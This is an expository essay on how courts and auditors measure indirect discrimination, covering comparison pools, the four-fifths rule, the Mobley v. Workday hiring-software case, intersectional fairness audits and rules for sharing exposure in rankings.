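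The result can depend on whether courts compare the people who meet a condition or the people who fail it. In the case about the two-year condition, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met it, so women were 11 percent less likely than men to qualify. But 22.6 percent of men and 31.1 percent of women failed it, so women were 38 percent more likely to be excluded. The European court thought the difference was too small on its face to establish discrimination. When the case returned to London, a majority of the House of Lords, then the highest British court, found that the rule did have a greater adverse impact on women but was justified.

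### Rutherford and the age limit

The clearest dispute over which side to count concerned two men who had worked past the usual retirement age. Ashtiany's *Rutherford saga* recounts that Harvest Town Circle made John Rutherford redundant at 67 in 1998, and that a Mr Bentley lost his job at 73 in 2001 when his employer became insolvent. British law barred employees over 65 from claiming for unfair dismissal or redundancy pay. Britain had no age discrimination law in force yet, so the men argued that the age limit was indirect sex discrimination because more men than women worked beyond 65.

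Their success depended on the pool of people compared. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry -v- Rutherford and anor*, the employment tribunal, which ruled for the men, looked at people aged 55 to 74, for whom retirement was a real issue. The government appealed, and in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Rutherford and Another* (2003) the appeal tribunal held that the proper pool was the whole workforce. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2004. According to the extract in JURIST's *Rutherford & Anor v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (2004), it also wanted the comparison to start with the proportions of men and women who could meet the requirement of being under 65.

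Widening the pool adds millions of younger workers whom the age limit doesn't yet affect. In a workforce of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, for example, 130 men and 90 women might be over 65.

| | Men | Women | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young enough to claim | 9,870 | 9,910 | Women are 1.004 times as likely |
| Too old to claim | 130 | 90 | Men are 1.44 times as likely |

An advantage-led approach compares the people in the first row, who keep the benefit, while a disadvantage-led approach compares those in the second, who lose it. The gap is 0.4 percentage points in both rows, but it looks trivial beside 99 percent and substantial beside 1 percent.

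All five judges in the House of Lords dismissed the men's appeal on 3 May 2006, though they did not agree on why. One way to reach that result is to compare men and women across the whole workforce and conclude that they had almost equal access to the benefit. A passage quoted in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Rutherford and others* (2006) supports this approach for extreme cases. According to the passage, the larger the advantaged majority among both men and women, the harder it is to give much weight to a comparison of the disadvantaged minorities. The ratio between two tiny percentages can be large even when it concerns very few people.

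But a harm can be serious even if few people suffer it. If a medicine killed 3 in every 10,000 men and 1 in every 10,000 women, nobody would dismiss the difference by pointing out that 99.97 percent of men and 99.99 percent of women survived. Rutherford and Bentley could similarly argue that the age limit mattered only to the people it excluded, who were disproportionately men.

Lord Scott and Lord Rodger rejected the men's argument at an earlier point. Everyone who worked past 65 lost the protection, so on their view the age limit treated the sexes alike. More men than women chose to go on working, but the age limit had not caused that. Baroness Hale reached a similar conclusion by excluding people who had no interest in the benefit and comparing only the men and women who wanted to claim after 65, none of whom could.

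This narrow pool would be dangerous as a general method, because any rule passes a test that counts only the people it excludes. Wachter and colleagues mention a hypothetical airline that hires only pilots taller than 1.80 metres as an obvious case of indirect discrimination against women. If the pool contained only people of 1.80 metres or less, the rule would exclude all the men and all the women in it, at identical rates. The judges could answer that everybody who lives long enough turns 65, while most women never reach 1.80 metres. But the men's complaint concerned people who were still working at 65, and sex did influence who was in that group.

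Lawyers disagreed about what the case had settled. Ashtiany welcomed it as a clarification. But Barnett (2006), in *House of Lords dismisses Rutherford appeal*, reported on the day of the decision that Lord Walker himself admitted the five different speeches yielded no obvious principle.

### The same arithmetic on a page of results

The age limit left nearly everyone on the favourable side. A ranking usually leaves nearly everyone on the unfavourable side, because few ranked parties are seen. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women match an employer's search, and the first page shows 15 of the men and 5 of the women.

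| | Men | Women | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown on the first page | 15 (1.5%) | 5 (0.5%) | One third |
| Left off it | 985 (98.5%) | 995 (99.5%) | 1.01 times |

Here the difference looks large under the advantage-led approach and very small under the disadvantage-led approach, the opposite of the retirement figures. Neither approach consistently favours claimants, because the rarer outcome tends to give the more striking ratio. A platform could report that women were only 1 percent more likely to miss the first page, a campaign group could report that men were three times as likely to appear on it, and both would be telling the truth.

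Wachter and colleagues recommend looking at the composition of both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group. Women are 25 percent of the people on this page and about 50 percent of those left off it, so comparing the two groups makes the imbalance clear. To show why both are necessary, they imagine a company that rejects candidates at equal rates across sex and ethnicity yet hires only white men. Such a company is impossible, because equal rejection rates would mean equal hiring rates, but their point holds if the rejection rates are close. When a company hires 10 people from 1,000 applicants, the rejected candidates will have nearly the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the applicants, even if everyone hired is a white man.

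For a list of search results, the chance of being shown is usually a better figure to compare than the chance of being left out. A place on the first page is the benefit the system distributes. Nearly everyone is left out of a short list, so being left out is little evidence of how the system treated a person. A single page is still weak evidence, because if sex made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 on about one page in 24. The same split across hundreds of independent searches would be very hard to attribute to chance.

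### What a group's disadvantage means for one person

Even convincing group figures don't settle an individual's claim. In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that Home Office staff had to pass to be promoted. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was about 40 percent of the rate for white candidates, and the rate for candidates over 35 was about 37 percent of the rate for younger ones. Nobody could explain these differences, but the Court of Appeal had required the claimants to show why their groups had lower pass rates.

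The Supreme Court ruled that a claimant must show that the test put the group at a disadvantage, but no longer has to explain why it did. Statistics can be used to show the disadvantage. The test need not disadvantage every member of the group, and many minority candidates passed. But the claimant must personally have suffered the same disadvantage as the group, in this case by failing. The employer can argue that a particular candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as arriving late or not finishing.

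Under *Essop*, people who object to a ranking don't have to show why it places their group lower. This helps them because even the model's designers may not know. A woman on the twentieth page of candidates wouldn't have to find the line in her CV that put her there, but she would need evidence that the system places women lower in general and that it placed her low. If she had applied after the employer filled the vacancy, the employer could argue that the system's treatment of women didn't cause her rejection.

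The court also addressed pools in a second case, *Naeem*, decided in the same judgment. Prison chaplains' pay rose with length of service. Muslim chaplains earned less on average than Christian ones because the Prison Service had not employed them on salaries before 2002. The difference would have disappeared if the pool had contained only chaplains who started in or after 2002. The court kept everyone on the pay scale in the pool because the pay rule affected all of them, favourably or unfavourably. (The employer still won because the pay system was justified while the service moved to a shorter scale.) By the same reasoning, a platform whose ranking rewards years of activity could not compare only its newest members.

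### The American four-fifths rule

In the United States, where indirect discrimination is called disparate impact, four federal agencies published guidelines in 1978 on how employers select staff. The agencies divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, and generally treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and the ratio doesn't settle a case on its own. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.

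By this rule, the page with 15 men and 5 women fails badly, with a ratio of 0.33. The two-year condition in *Seymour-Smith* would pass at 0.89. The age limit in the imaginary workforce above would also pass, at 0.996, because the rule counts selections and not rejections. That makes it an advantage-led test, which is much less sensitive to differences between groups when nearly everyone succeeds than when few people do.

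The choice of comparison group also matters. Suppose an employer invites 12 percent of Asian applicants to interview, 10 percent of white applicants, 9.5 percent of Hispanic applicants and 9 percent of Black applicants.

| Group | Selection rate | Ratio to the most selected group | Ratio to white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 12% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| White | 10% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 9.5% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
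| Black | 9% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Hispanic and Black applicants fall below 0.8 when compared with the most selected group, but no group does when compared with white applicants. An advantage of using the most selected group is that no one decides beforehand which group is privileged, so the rule could also flag white applicants. But a very small group can distort the comparison. If three of five applicants from one group get interviews, the rate to match is 60 percent, and almost every other group will appear disadvantaged.

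New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, uses the same comparison for automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2 percent of the data. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, and it doesn't cover age.

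For tools that produce scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. This measure works poorly for rankings. If a list has 50 men and 50 women, and 25 of each score above the median, the audit would show a perfect ratio of 1.00 even if the first ten places all went to men. An employer who read only the first ten CVs would then never see a woman. Employers risk penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

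### Disparate impact after Executive Order 14281

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact as far as the law permits. The order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, to stop relying on disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department withdrew its regulations against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

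An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal law on employment discrimination in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the age discrimination statute in 2005. Workers and applicants can therefore still sue, but they can no longer count on the EEOC to investigate or to support them in court. Losing that help matters most when the evidence is statistical and the employer or its software supplier holds the data.

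Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case about ranking software is a private lawsuit against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The EEOC supported him at an early stage, before the executive order. On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could choose to join.

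In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin defined the group as people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday automatically rejected the applicant.

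Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin disagreed and cited Candidate Skills Match, a feature that labels an applicant's fit for a job as strong, good, fair or low. A "low" label could amount to denying a recommendation. She did not decide whether "fair" or "good" would, and told the two sides to work out a definition.

That detail could decide whether a disparity exists. Suppose the feature labels 100 older and 100 younger applicants as follows.

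| Label | Aged 40 and over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 30 |
| Good | 30 | 30 |
| Fair | 30 | 20 |
| Low | 20 | 20 |

The same labels can fail or pass the four-fifths rule depending on which ones count as a recommendation. If only "strong" counts, 20 percent of older and 30 percent of younger applicants are recommended, a ratio of 0.67, which fails. If "good" also counts, the rates are 50 and 60 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.83, which passes. If anything above "low" counts, the rates are equal.

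Workday also argued that employers use its software in different ways and can switch the AI features off. Lin answered that the definition already excludes applicants whom an employer sorted purely by its own criteria, because the employer would then be using Workday's product like a spreadsheet. For everyone else, she treated the AI system as a single policy, even if its effects vary between employers. In the terms of *Allonby*, she provisionally took the contested rule to cover Workday's whole system instead of dividing it by employer.

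The company wanted to limit the group to people who had met the minimum qualifications for every job they sought and had never succeeded. Lin refused because the alleged injury is the loss of a chance to compete on an equal footing, which applicants can suffer even if they would not have got the job. This harm is closer to exposure than to outcomes. Qualifications may still matter later, when the court considers damages or when Mobley tries to prove a disparity from data that mix qualified and unqualified people. The order settled who may join the lawsuit but left open which pool the statisticians must use.

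Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible to join the group. More than 15,000 have joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge let related claims under California law continue in June 2026. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger classes, including the Black applicants described in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026).

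On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It says the three disputed features were built by two companies and trained on different data, which is an argument against treating them as one rule. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

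Comparing employers with and without the feature could be useful, but these reports are a poor basis for it because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly describe rejections, whatever software the employer used. A proper test would compare the success rates of all older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. According to Workday, the data handed over so far contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work histories could be used to estimate age. She will hear both of Workday's challenges on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

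## Can a ranking be fair by one grouping and unfair by another?

The Workday plaintiffs have a collective for applicants aged 40 and over, and want a separate class for Black applicants. Each claim needs its own comparison. A ranking system can pass one and fail the other, or pass both and still put older Black applicants near the bottom.

### Three rankings of eight people

The eight applicants are two older men (OM), two younger men (YM), two older women (OW) and two younger women (YW). All are equally suited to the job, and three algorithms rank them in different orders.

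| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | OM | YM | YM | OM | YW | OW | OW | YW |
| Ranking B | YW | YM | YM | YW | OM | OW | OW | OM |
| Ranking C | OM | YW | YW | OM | OW | YM | YM | OW |

With the usual exposure weights, from 1.00 for first place to 0.32 for eighth, the average exposure of each group is as follows.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B | Ranking C |
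|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Women | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| **Lower divided by higher, by sex** | **0.54** | **0.86** | **0.86** |
| Older applicants | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Younger applicants | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| **Lower divided by higher, by age** | **0.86** | **0.54** | **0.85** |
| Older men | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Younger men | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Older women | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
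| Younger women | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| **Lowest subgroup divided by highest** | **0.48** | **0.48** | **0.48** |

Suppose an auditor fails any ranking with a ratio below 0.8. If she groups people by sex, A is the discriminatory algorithm and B is acceptable. If she groups them by age, B is discriminatory and A is acceptable. (The threshold of 0.8 is borrowed from the four-fifths rule for selection rates and serves only as an illustration here.)

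Older women get the least exposure of any subgroup in both A and B, 0.48 times as much as the best-placed subgroup. But older people as a whole get slightly more exposure than younger people in A, and women get slightly more than men in B, so checking only age in A or only sex in B would count older women among the better-off.

Ranking C passes both checks, yet older women and younger men each get about half the exposure of older men. New York City's audits, which leave out age, would show no problem with C.

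A well-meant repair can produce the same result. Suppose the company behind ranking A learns that the ranking fails the check by sex, and swaps the two younger men with the two younger women. The ratio by sex rises from 0.54 to 0.85 and the ratio by age stays at 0.86, so the new order passes both checks even though the older women are still sixth and seventh.

### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Its example is a hypothetical population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. The classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair by either grouping alone, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

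This can happen without anyone planning it. Kearns and colleagues found similar, if less extreme, patterns when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common techniques for making models fairer often equalise results for each characteristic separately but leave large gaps between groups defined by a combination of characteristics.

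The obvious remedy is to also check the combined groups. For each group, Kearns and colleagues multiply its share of the population by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. If the result exceeds a limit chosen in advance, they call the group an "unfair certificate", meaning proof that the classifier fails the test. In their example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the result is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125.

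Weighting by size keeps the audit from focusing on tiny groups, but it can also miss a small group that the ranking treats worse than a larger one. Suppose a job site shows 20 percent of applicants on its first page, and a group's score is its share of applicants multiplied by how far it falls short of that 20 percent. Older women are 10 percent of applicants and 5 percent of them reach the page, so their score is 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.015. Deaf older women are 0.5 percent of applicants and none of them reach the page, so their score is 0.005 × 0.20, or 0.001. With a limit of 0.01, the audit flags older women but not deaf older women.

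The number of groups also grows quickly as characteristics are added. A group's description can specify either value of a two-valued characteristic or leave it open, so ten such characteristics give 59,048 possible groups and 20 give about 3.5 billion.

Kearns and colleagues avoid checking these groups one by one by training a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected characteristics alone. If the decisions are unrelated to any combination of race and gender, the second model can't do better than making the same guess for everyone. If it does better, the rule it has learned identifies a group that the classifier treats differently.

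Finding the best such rule can be extremely hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that the audit is essentially as hard as a learning problem already known to be intractable in the worst case, even for simple descriptions such as "female and over 50". Under standard assumptions, no method can guarantee an answer for every dataset in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. Much of machine learning faces the same obstacle, and approximate methods usually work anyway. But an approximate audit can miss an unfair group.

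The researchers also used the audit to train fairer models. Their procedure alternates between reducing a model's errors and penalising it for the subgroup it currently treats worst. They tested it by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. They protected 18 characteristics, mostly related to race, and measured unfairness by how often the model wrongly labelled communities as high-crime. The most accurate models were wrong about 12 percent of the time, with an unfairness score of 0.025. Removing the measured unfairness raised the error to about 21 percent, while a model that always predicted low crime would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The researchers measured fairness on the same data they used for training, so the test doesn't show whether the models would be as fair on new cases.

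### Searching for groups nobody named

An auditor who uses this method still has to decide which characteristics to protect. *Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (Li, Moskovitch and Jagadish, 2023) gives an example where the right choice was far from obvious. When schools cancelled exams during the COVID-19 pandemic, one model assigned grades based partly on each school's past results. It predicted that students from low-income families would fail Spanish, even if they were native speakers. Few auditors would think of a school's identification number as a protected characteristic. A check on Hispanic students as a whole might also have missed the problem, because those in poor districts were only a small fraction of them.

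Li and colleagues' method looks for such groups in a finished ranking, using every characteristic in the data. The user sets the minimum size of group to report and the minimum representation a group should have, such as 80 percent of its proportional share of the top places. The program begins with broad groups, such as all women. If a group has too few top places, the program reports it and doesn't divide it further. Otherwise, the program adds another characteristic and checks the narrower groups inside it.

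In the top four places of ranking C, with groups as small as two allowed, this search would first find that men, women, older applicants and younger applicants each have exactly their share of two places. It would then report older women and younger men, who have none. In ranking A it would report women and stop, so it would not report older women separately. This keeps the report short, but it can hide that one part of a group is doing worse than the rest.

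The program repeats the search for lists of different lengths because a top ten with five urban and five rural students may still have all the urban students in the first five places.

They also prove that no method can list all such groups in polynomial time, because the list can be enormous. In their construction, a ranking of 21 people with 20 yes-or-no characteristics contains at least 184,756 under-represented groups. In tests on criminal justice, school and credit records, the program reported fewer than 100 groups 97.58 percent of the time. But the researchers had chosen settings that would usually keep the number between 1 and 100, so other settings could produce much longer lists.

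The result also depends on the definition of under-representation. Li and colleagues ranked 395 Portuguese students by their maths grades and compared three ways of searching the top ten.

- A search based on proportional shares reported two groups, which were girls and students with rural addresses.
- A search with a fixed minimum reported five. One was boys, who had seven of the ten places. The minimum required every group to fill all ten, which boys and girls can't both do.
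- The method in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), which considers every sufficiently large group and measures how far its average result differs from everyone's, reported 28.

All three searches need data with labelled characteristics. *Mining the Minoria* (2024) tries to do without labels by looking for regions of a dataset that contain few examples and where a model performs badly. In a set of Chicago crime records, the method picked out the north side of the city.

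### Small samples and false alarms

The main objection to checking so many groups is that small ones often do badly by chance. With the eight applicants, first place gets so much exposure that no fixed order can give every subgroup 0.8 of the top subgroup's exposure, and the most even order reaches only 0.62. If someone shuffled the eight at random, the worst-placed subgroup would do at least as badly as in ranking A about 41 percent of the time. One list like A is therefore very weak evidence that an algorithm disfavours older women.

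*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out that comparing the best and worst subgroups requires figures for all of them, even those with hardly any data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a point at which the uncertainty in a measurement exceeds the disparity. It adds that the four-fifths rule can miss real disparities and flag false ones. Suppose a site shows 20 percent of all applicants but only 1 of the 10 from a small group. That ratio of 0.5 fails the rule, yet a group of ten with the same chances as everyone else would have one member or none shown about 38 percent of the time. Conversely, a ratio of 0.85 among 100,000 applicants passes the rule even though chance could hardly explain the gap.

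Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 groups that the system treats equally, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 50 groups will appear to suffer discrimination. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each group as the number of tests increases.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If a subgroup's selection rate is 10 percentage points below everyone else's, and the plausible range for that gap is 2 to 18 points, the measure counts 2. If the range instead runs from a 23-point disadvantage to a 3-point advantage, the measure counts 0. This should prevent many false alarms, but a score of zero doesn't establish fairness, because a very small group might score zero even if the system discriminated against it severely.

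Kearns and colleagues reply to the objection by limiting which groups an auditor may consider. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of everyone it misclassifies, so an auditor who can define groups after seeing the results can always find one that is treated unfairly. If groups must have simple descriptions in terms of protected characteristics, the data needed grow with the number of characteristics, not the number of groups. Going from 10 to 20 characteristics multiplies the possible groups by about 59,000 but only roughly doubles the data required. This answer works well for large groups but much less well for small ones, because the guarantee applies to a score that weights each gap by the group's size.

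### Groups without social meaning

A search for underrepresented groups might find that a job site shows too few left-handed applicants with Hotmail addresses. Even if that pattern is real, it may not matter much to anyone. Wachter and colleagues observe that algorithms can act on groups unlike those the law has historically protected, and that their members may never know it. Such people have no shared history of exclusion and usually no legal claim.

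One response is to combine only characteristics that already matter in law. *On uses, mis-uses and non-uses of intersectionality before the Court of Justice* recommends organising the law on combined discrimination around gender, race and disability, to keep it focused. That would exclude the Hotmail users and might also exclude the students in the grading example, whose schools were the best clue to what had gone wrong.

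An odd group can therefore be worth investigating even if it has no claim of its own. Li and colleagues add a step that estimates which characteristics most influenced a group's position. One search of the Portuguese data found students whose mothers had only a primary education, and the estimate correctly identified the final maths grade, the only characteristic the ranking used. Few of these students ranked near the top because most had lower grades. An investigator would still have to ask why their grades were lower and whether grades were a fair basis for the ranking.

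### Combined discrimination in EU law

The EU's highest court has considered a case in which a person's disadvantage came from two characteristics together. David Parris, a retired academic, wanted Trinity College Dublin's pension scheme to pay his civil partner a pension if Parris died first. The Irish legal rights organisation FLAC explains that the scheme paid survivors only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Parris and his partner entered a British civil partnership in 2009, but Irish law did not recognise it until 2011, when he was over 60.

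Under Irish law, gay members who turned 60 before 2011 could not meet the condition. Straight members of the same age could have married in time, and younger gay members still had time to enter a civil partnership.

Advocate General Kokott, an adviser to the court, thought this was indirect discrimination based on sexual orientation, according to the law firm William Fry. The court disagreed in its judgment of 24 November 2016. According to another law firm, Pinsent Masons, the court found no discrimination by orientation because EU law could not make Ireland recognise same-sex partnerships before Ireland chose to. It found no discrimination by age either, because EU law lets countries set ages for access to retirement benefits. The court then refused to recognise a "new category of discrimination" that arises only from a combination of characteristics.

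*Parris* isn't a pure case of fairness gerrymandering, because gay members as a whole were worse off under the rule than straight members, and the court rejected each claim for legal reasons, not because the numbers were equal. But the last step in the court's reasoning would be a serious obstacle for an older woman in ranking C. If a court considered the gaps by sex and by age too small, she could not rely on the much larger gap between older women and older men. She would have less need to in ranking A, where she could complain simply as a woman.

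EU Law Analysis (2016) immediately criticized the judgment as a failure to accept the reality of multiple discrimination. *On uses, mis-uses and non-uses of intersectionality* argues that judges could interpret the existing law to cover combinations if they considered its purpose.

EU law has since partly changed. Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, points out that the 2023 Pay Transparency Directive expressly includes intersectional discrimination, which is discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. One of those characteristics must be sex, so the directive would not have helped Parris, whose claim combined age and sexual orientation. The directive is also about pay, so it doesn't govern the order in which an employer sees applicants. Howard argues that the court should revisit *Parris* and read the older directives as including intersectional discrimination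 too. The court had not done so when the article appeared in December 2024.

Even if it does, the directives would leave gaps because, as Xenidis (2019) notes, they protect different characteristics in different areas of life. EU law forbids age discrimination in employment, for example, but not in the sale of goods and services. If a dating app hid an older woman's profile, she could therefore claim sex discrimination under EU law but not age discrimination, although national law may offer more protection.

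### Less discriminatory algorithms

In the United States, the question of conflicting groups arises after an employer or lender defends a disparity as necessary for its business. The claimant can then reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the business as well. For algorithms, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) defines such an alternative as an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in selection rates between groups.

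They argue that one almost always exists, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Similarly, when scores are close, a ranking can be reordered with little loss of value. For Singh and Joachims's six software applicants, alternating the men and women at the top reduced the list's value to employers by less than 1 percent.

Black and colleagues want the law to make companies search for these models before they use one that has a disparate impact. Developers already build and compare many versions, so checking for disparities too would cost them fairly little, whereas claimants rarely have the data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that the search is computationally intractable in general but probably feasible in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had smaller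 disparities on new data, occasionally with no loss of usefulness. They also warn that anyone can make a model look perfectly accurate and fair on past data by tailoring it to the people in that data. Courts therefore have to judge whether an alternative would work on future applicants.

The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor, Relman Colfax, examine its lending model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. By trying different combinations of inputs and settings, it also found models with smaller disparities whose performance was within the original model's margin of uncertainty. Upstart declined to adopt the proposed approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably less accurate. At the end, Relman Colfax (2024) still believed it had found an alternative that would probably have been viable.

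American regulators are now unlikely to impose a duty to search. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed or narrowed three protections against credit discrimination. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on 29 October. Law360's headline, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, indicates that this was the second such lawsuit.

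Black and colleagues' definition is clear when there is one gap to reduce, but it has no rule for combining several. If a woman sues over ranking A, she can offer B as a less discriminatory alternative, because it raises the ratio by sex from 0.54 to 0.86. If an older man then sues over B, he can offer A for the same reason. The employer has no business reason to prefer either ranking, because all eight applicants are equally suitable. Each ranking is therefore a less discriminatory alternative to the other.

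A court could avoid this circle by rejecting any alternative that creates a serious new gap for another protected group. It would then reject B as a replacement for A. But if it checked only sex and age separately, it would accept C, which leaves older women's exposure almost unchanged and cuts younger men's from 0.57 to 0.34. To notice this, the court would have to look at subgroups defined by both sex and age.

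A wider search can find an order better than all three, such as OM, YW, OW, YM, YM, OW, YW, OM. Its ratios are 0.85 by sex and 0.82 by age, and the worst-placed subgroup gets 0.62 of the best-placed one's exposure instead of 0.48. Compared with ranking A, exposure rises from 0.34 to 0.43 for older women and from 0.35 to 0.48 for younger women, while it falls from 0.72 to 0.66 for older men and from 0.57 to 0.41 for younger men. The younger men now get the least exposure, which they could call a new disadvantage. The women could answer that the men have only lost exposure they should never have had. To decide between them, a court would need a standard for how much exposure each group should get.

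## When is a smaller share of exposure unfair?

Singh and Joachims proposed three such standards in 2018, using the six software applicants as their example. When the applicants are sorted by relevance, the men average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims thought it reasonable to share exposure more evenly, even if the ranking became slightly less useful to employers. They didn't expect one standard to suit every ranking. Someone who searches for pictures of chief executives may want the results to reflect the share of chief executives who are women, while there is at most a weak case that books in a library deserve to be seen.

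### Three rules for sharing exposure

In the formulas below, E is a group's average exposure and R is its average relevance. C is its average number of clicks per viewer, assuming that a person's chance of being clicked is their exposure multiplied by their relevance.

| Rule | Condition | Singh and Joachims's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure parity | E(men) = E(women) | Demographic parity |
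| Proportional exposure | E(men)/R(men) = E(women)/R(women) | Disparate treatment |
| Proportional clicks | C(men)/R(men) = C(women)/R(women) | Disparate impact |

Two of the names come from American discrimination law, but the formulas are not the legal tests.

For the six applicants, the three rules produce nearly the same result. Exposure parity gives each group an average exposure of 0.55, proportional exposure gives the men 0.56 and the women 0.54, and proportional clicks gives each group about 0.55. The results differ more when the gap in relevance is larger. Under proportional exposure, someone half as relevant as another person gets half the exposure, and each viewer who looks is half as likely to click, so they get a quarter as many clicks. Proportional clicks would give them half as many, which requires the same exposure as the more relevant person. This rule is therefore close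 to exposure parity whenever the members of each group are similar to one another.

No single order of the six satisfies any of these rules exactly, because first place gets so much exposure. The group that holds it has an average exposure of at least 0.58, and the other group at most 0.52. Singh and Joachims therefore vary the order between employers. Their program calculates a probability for each applicant in each place, 36 in all, to make the ranking as useful to employers as the rule allows. It then finds a few ordinary lists that produce these probabilities when each is shown to the right share of employers. Two lists were enough for exposure parity in this example, and three for each of the other rules. The groups' exposure is fair only on average across employers, so a woman whom just one employer considers gets whatever place she has on that employer's list.

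Exposure parity makes the ranking only slightly less useful to employers here because the applicants are almost equally suitable, but the rule ignores relevance. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 while the men's stayed around 0.8, the rule would require the same mixture of orders, and the ranking would become about 21 percent less useful to employers.

### One list, three verdicts

The choice of rule can determine whether the women, or even the men, count as unfairly treated. Suppose the three men stay in the first three places with an average relevance of 0.79, and only the women's relevance changes.

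| Women's average relevance | Disadvantaged by exposure parity | Disadvantaged by proportional exposure | Disadvantaged by proportional clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Women (0.71 against 0.39) | Women (0.90 against 0.51) | Women (0.71 against 0.39) |
| 0.435 | Women (0.71 against 0.39) | Nobody (0.90 against 0.90) | Women (0.71 against 0.39) |
| 0.30 | Women (0.71 against 0.39) | Men (0.90 against 1.30) | Women (0.71 against 0.39) |

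The figures in brackets are the quantities each rule compares, with the men's first. In the middle row, the ranking is unfair to the women under exposure parity but not under proportional exposure, because the women have 55 percent of the men's exposure and 55 percent of the men's relevance.

In the bottom row, the men hold the top three places and still count as disadvantaged. Their relevance is 2.6 times the women's, but their exposure is only 1.8 times as high, the most that any order of six people can give them. Singh and Joachims note that in such cases no ranking satisfies the rule unless more people join the list. An auditor who relied on proportional exposure alone would report discrimination against men that no reordering could remove.

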